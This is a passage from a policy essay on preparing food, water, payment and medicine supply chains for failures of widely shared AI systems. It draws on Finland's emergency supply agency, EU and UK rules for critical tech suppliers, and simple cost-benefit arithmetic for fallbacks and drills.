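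The public pays for the fund through a fee collected mainly on electricity use. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* estimates that the fee will raise €66 million in 2026 and, after an increase, €92 million in 2027, or about €16 per person. Before the increase, the agency had persistent deficits and gave up some measures that it considered important. When the government adopted new supply goals in October 2024, an agency director said that meeting them would require sufficient resources, according to the agency's *The new Government Decision on the Objectives of Security of Supply* (2024). Income from the fee then fell from €38.4 million in 2024 to €36.4 million in 2025.

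Finland used its reserves in a real emergency in March 2020, when it opened its medical stockpile and sent hospitals masks that were old but still usable. When its supply agency tried to buy more from China, the first large delivery failed tests, and the agency's head resigned. The stockpile was more reliable here than hurried buying. But Finland's lorries, shops and banks were all working, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the country could distribute grain during a wider failure.

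Distribution is probably the weaker part of Finland's preparations. The National Emergency Supply Agency acknowledges that water backup systems and the reliability of grocery shops need improvement. It plans a network of about 300 food shops and 120 filling stations with backup power (*Acquisition of pilot shops for the TOIMIVA network continues*, 2025). Each shop would have to serve almost 19,000 people, and customers in most areas might have to travel up to 50 kilometres. The network was still at the pilot stage in April 2026, when the agency invited bids for a feasibility study of the national version (*Toteutettavuustutkimus*, 2026).

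Customers also need a way to pay. Finnish banks plan to use backup systems to keep card and mobile payments working for groceries, medicine and fuel, according to Finance Finland's *Payment services in Finland*. That plan covers disruptions in otherwise normal conditions. For a worse failure, the cheapest addition might be a paper ration list at each of the 300 shops, which would let staff hand out food without a payment system.

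### The rules in 2026

The strictest rules on shared technology suppliers apply to finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, treats any outside company that provides software, cloud computing or data analysis to a financial firm as a technology supplier, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. DORA therefore covers a company that sells fraud-detection AI to a bank. The bank must include certain terms in the contract and, if the AI supports an important function, plan how to leave the supplier.

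Only suppliers that the EU calls critical come under direct European oversight. In November 2025, EU financial regulators published a list of 19, including cloud, data-centre and network companies (Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025)). They started with financial firms' registers of technology contracts (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)), then considered how much harm a supplier's failure would do and how easily customers could replace it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on the list, and regulators can examine their governance, risk management and resilience, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The list includes no company whose main business is making AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

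Britain has a similar regime, which began covering its first four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, on 13 July 2026 (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). Regulators can require them to report incidents, assess their own weaknesses and test how they would cope with severe failures (Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). In January 2026, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to add the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). So far the regime covers AI mainly where one of these four companies supplies or hosts it. Linklaters expects the Treasury to add more companies over time (*UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*).

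Both regimes protect payments but leave out food, water, power and medicine. A grocer benefits indirectly if regulators make its cloud provider more reliable for banks. But the rules don't require regulators to ask what would happen to the grocer's orders if that provider failed.

The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC fills part of this gap, because it covers industrial control in places such as waterworks, power stations and drug factories. The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain what their AI does and warn customers if they find it can give improper advice. They also say that operators should be able to turn AI features off, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

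All of this is voluntary. A small water company may find it hard to get such terms from a large AI supplier, which has no duty to offer them. The guidance also barely covers business software, such as a wholesaler's ordering system or a pharmacy's stock records, although these can stop deliveries as completely as a broken pump. The EU's NIS2 directive on cyber security requires larger food and health companies to plan for backups and continuity, but it does not set a minimum amount of food or medicine they must be able to deliver without AI.

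### Why firms spend too little on fallback

A firm that pays for a fallback bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Let *c* be the yearly cost of the fallback, *q* the yearly chance of a joint failure, *l* the loss that the firm would avoid, and *s* the loss that everyone else would avoid. The firm gains from buying the fallback only if

*c* < *q* × *l*,

while society as a whole gains if

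*c* < *q* × (*l* + *s*).

Suppose a bakery's fallback costs €20,000 a year, and the chance of a joint failure is 1% a year. If the fallback would save the bakery €500,000 in a failure, it is worth €5,000 a year to the owner, who won't buy it. If it would also save customers from €5 million of harm, it is worth €55,000 a year to society.

A bakery's owner can also lose less when every bakery fails at once than when only theirs does, because customers can't switch to a competitor and stay there. The owner may also expect the government to help, or customers to blame the AI supplier. But the only bakery still working could charge very high prices, which is a reason to keep a fallback. That reason is weak if the government would cap prices or if customers could not pay.

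The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few shared suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly, according to HM Treasury (2024). A bank can check its own contract with a cloud company, but it has little reason to consider how many other banks use the same company.

Finance Finland's *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2026) argues that market-led preparation is more flexible and effective than legislation. It points out that laws reach only some of the companies involved, and that rules for one sector can't solve a payment failure caused by a power cut. Finance Finland represents the companies that would have to follow the rules, but its second point is sound, since a bank can't restore a shop's power. The record of voluntary preparation is mixed. Finnish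 companies take an active part in joint exercises, but the National Emergency Supply Agency reports that interviews with 140 companies found no improvement in their cyber security capabilities since 2022, although the threats had grown.

Different ways of paying suit different measures. A national fee works well for grain, because everyone benefits and the state can store it. A legal duty is better for drills and hand controls, because each firm needs its own. If every bakery must keep a fallback, none can undercut the others by dropping it, and customers pay through slightly higher prices. Suppliers could pay for staged updates and spare capacity, and would pass on some of the cost. Finland's fee is no higher for firms that rely on a widely shared AI, so it gives them no reason to choose a less common one.

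### When protection does harm

Backups can cause failures of their own. Suppose a bakery's AI is down for nine hours a year, and a backup would cover eight of them. If the switch to the backup misfires twice a year and stops orders for five hours each time, the backup causes ten hours of downtime and prevents only eight. AWS's 2025 outage began with a conflict between copies of a program that were supposed to back one another up.

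The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that redundancy can also change how people behave. Guards may be less careful if they assume that other guards will catch an intruder, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. A second AI that checks the first could have the same effect on a mill's staff. These are good reasons to prefer simple backups and to test the switch regularly, but they apply less to stored grain, which cannot send a false command to the mill.

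Running a plant by hand can be more dangerous than leaving the AI in control. If people make three times as many errors as the AI, 12 days of manual control a year would add about 7% to the plant's yearly errors. A badly run drill can cause much more harm. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. To carry out the test, operators had put the reactor in an unstable state and disabled some of its protection.

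Most drills in the bread chain would be far less risky, and a bakery could reduce the risk further by starting on a quiet day. Staff at a water plant could first write down what they would do while the AI remained in control, then compare their decisions with the AI's. This would test their judgement safely but would not reveal a stuck valve or a missing password, so they would still need practice on the real equipment. Where people are too slow or make too many mistakes, a simple controller would be a better fallback.

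AI could also make supplies more reliable. In an invented example in the CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance, a company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and aims to cut downtime by a quarter. The head of Finland's supply council writes in the National Emergency Supply Agency's review that AI could improve forecasting and incident handling. The agency's director general says in the same review that dependence on AI and automation increases both efficiency and vulnerability.

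Both can be right, because a system can fail less often and still do more damage when it fails. Suppose AI cuts a town's food-supply interruptions from 20 hours a year to 10, but adds a 30-day outage once a century. The average still falls, to about 17 hours a year. But a town with three days of food could easily survive the old interruptions and might not survive the 30-day outage.

Giving up the AI would be an expensive way to avoid that outage. If AI saved a wholesaler 5% of its costs, the wholesaler could spend a fifth of the savings on practice drills, extra stock and a simple backup ordering program, and still cut its costs by 4%. It would be more likely to spend that money if its rivals had to as well.
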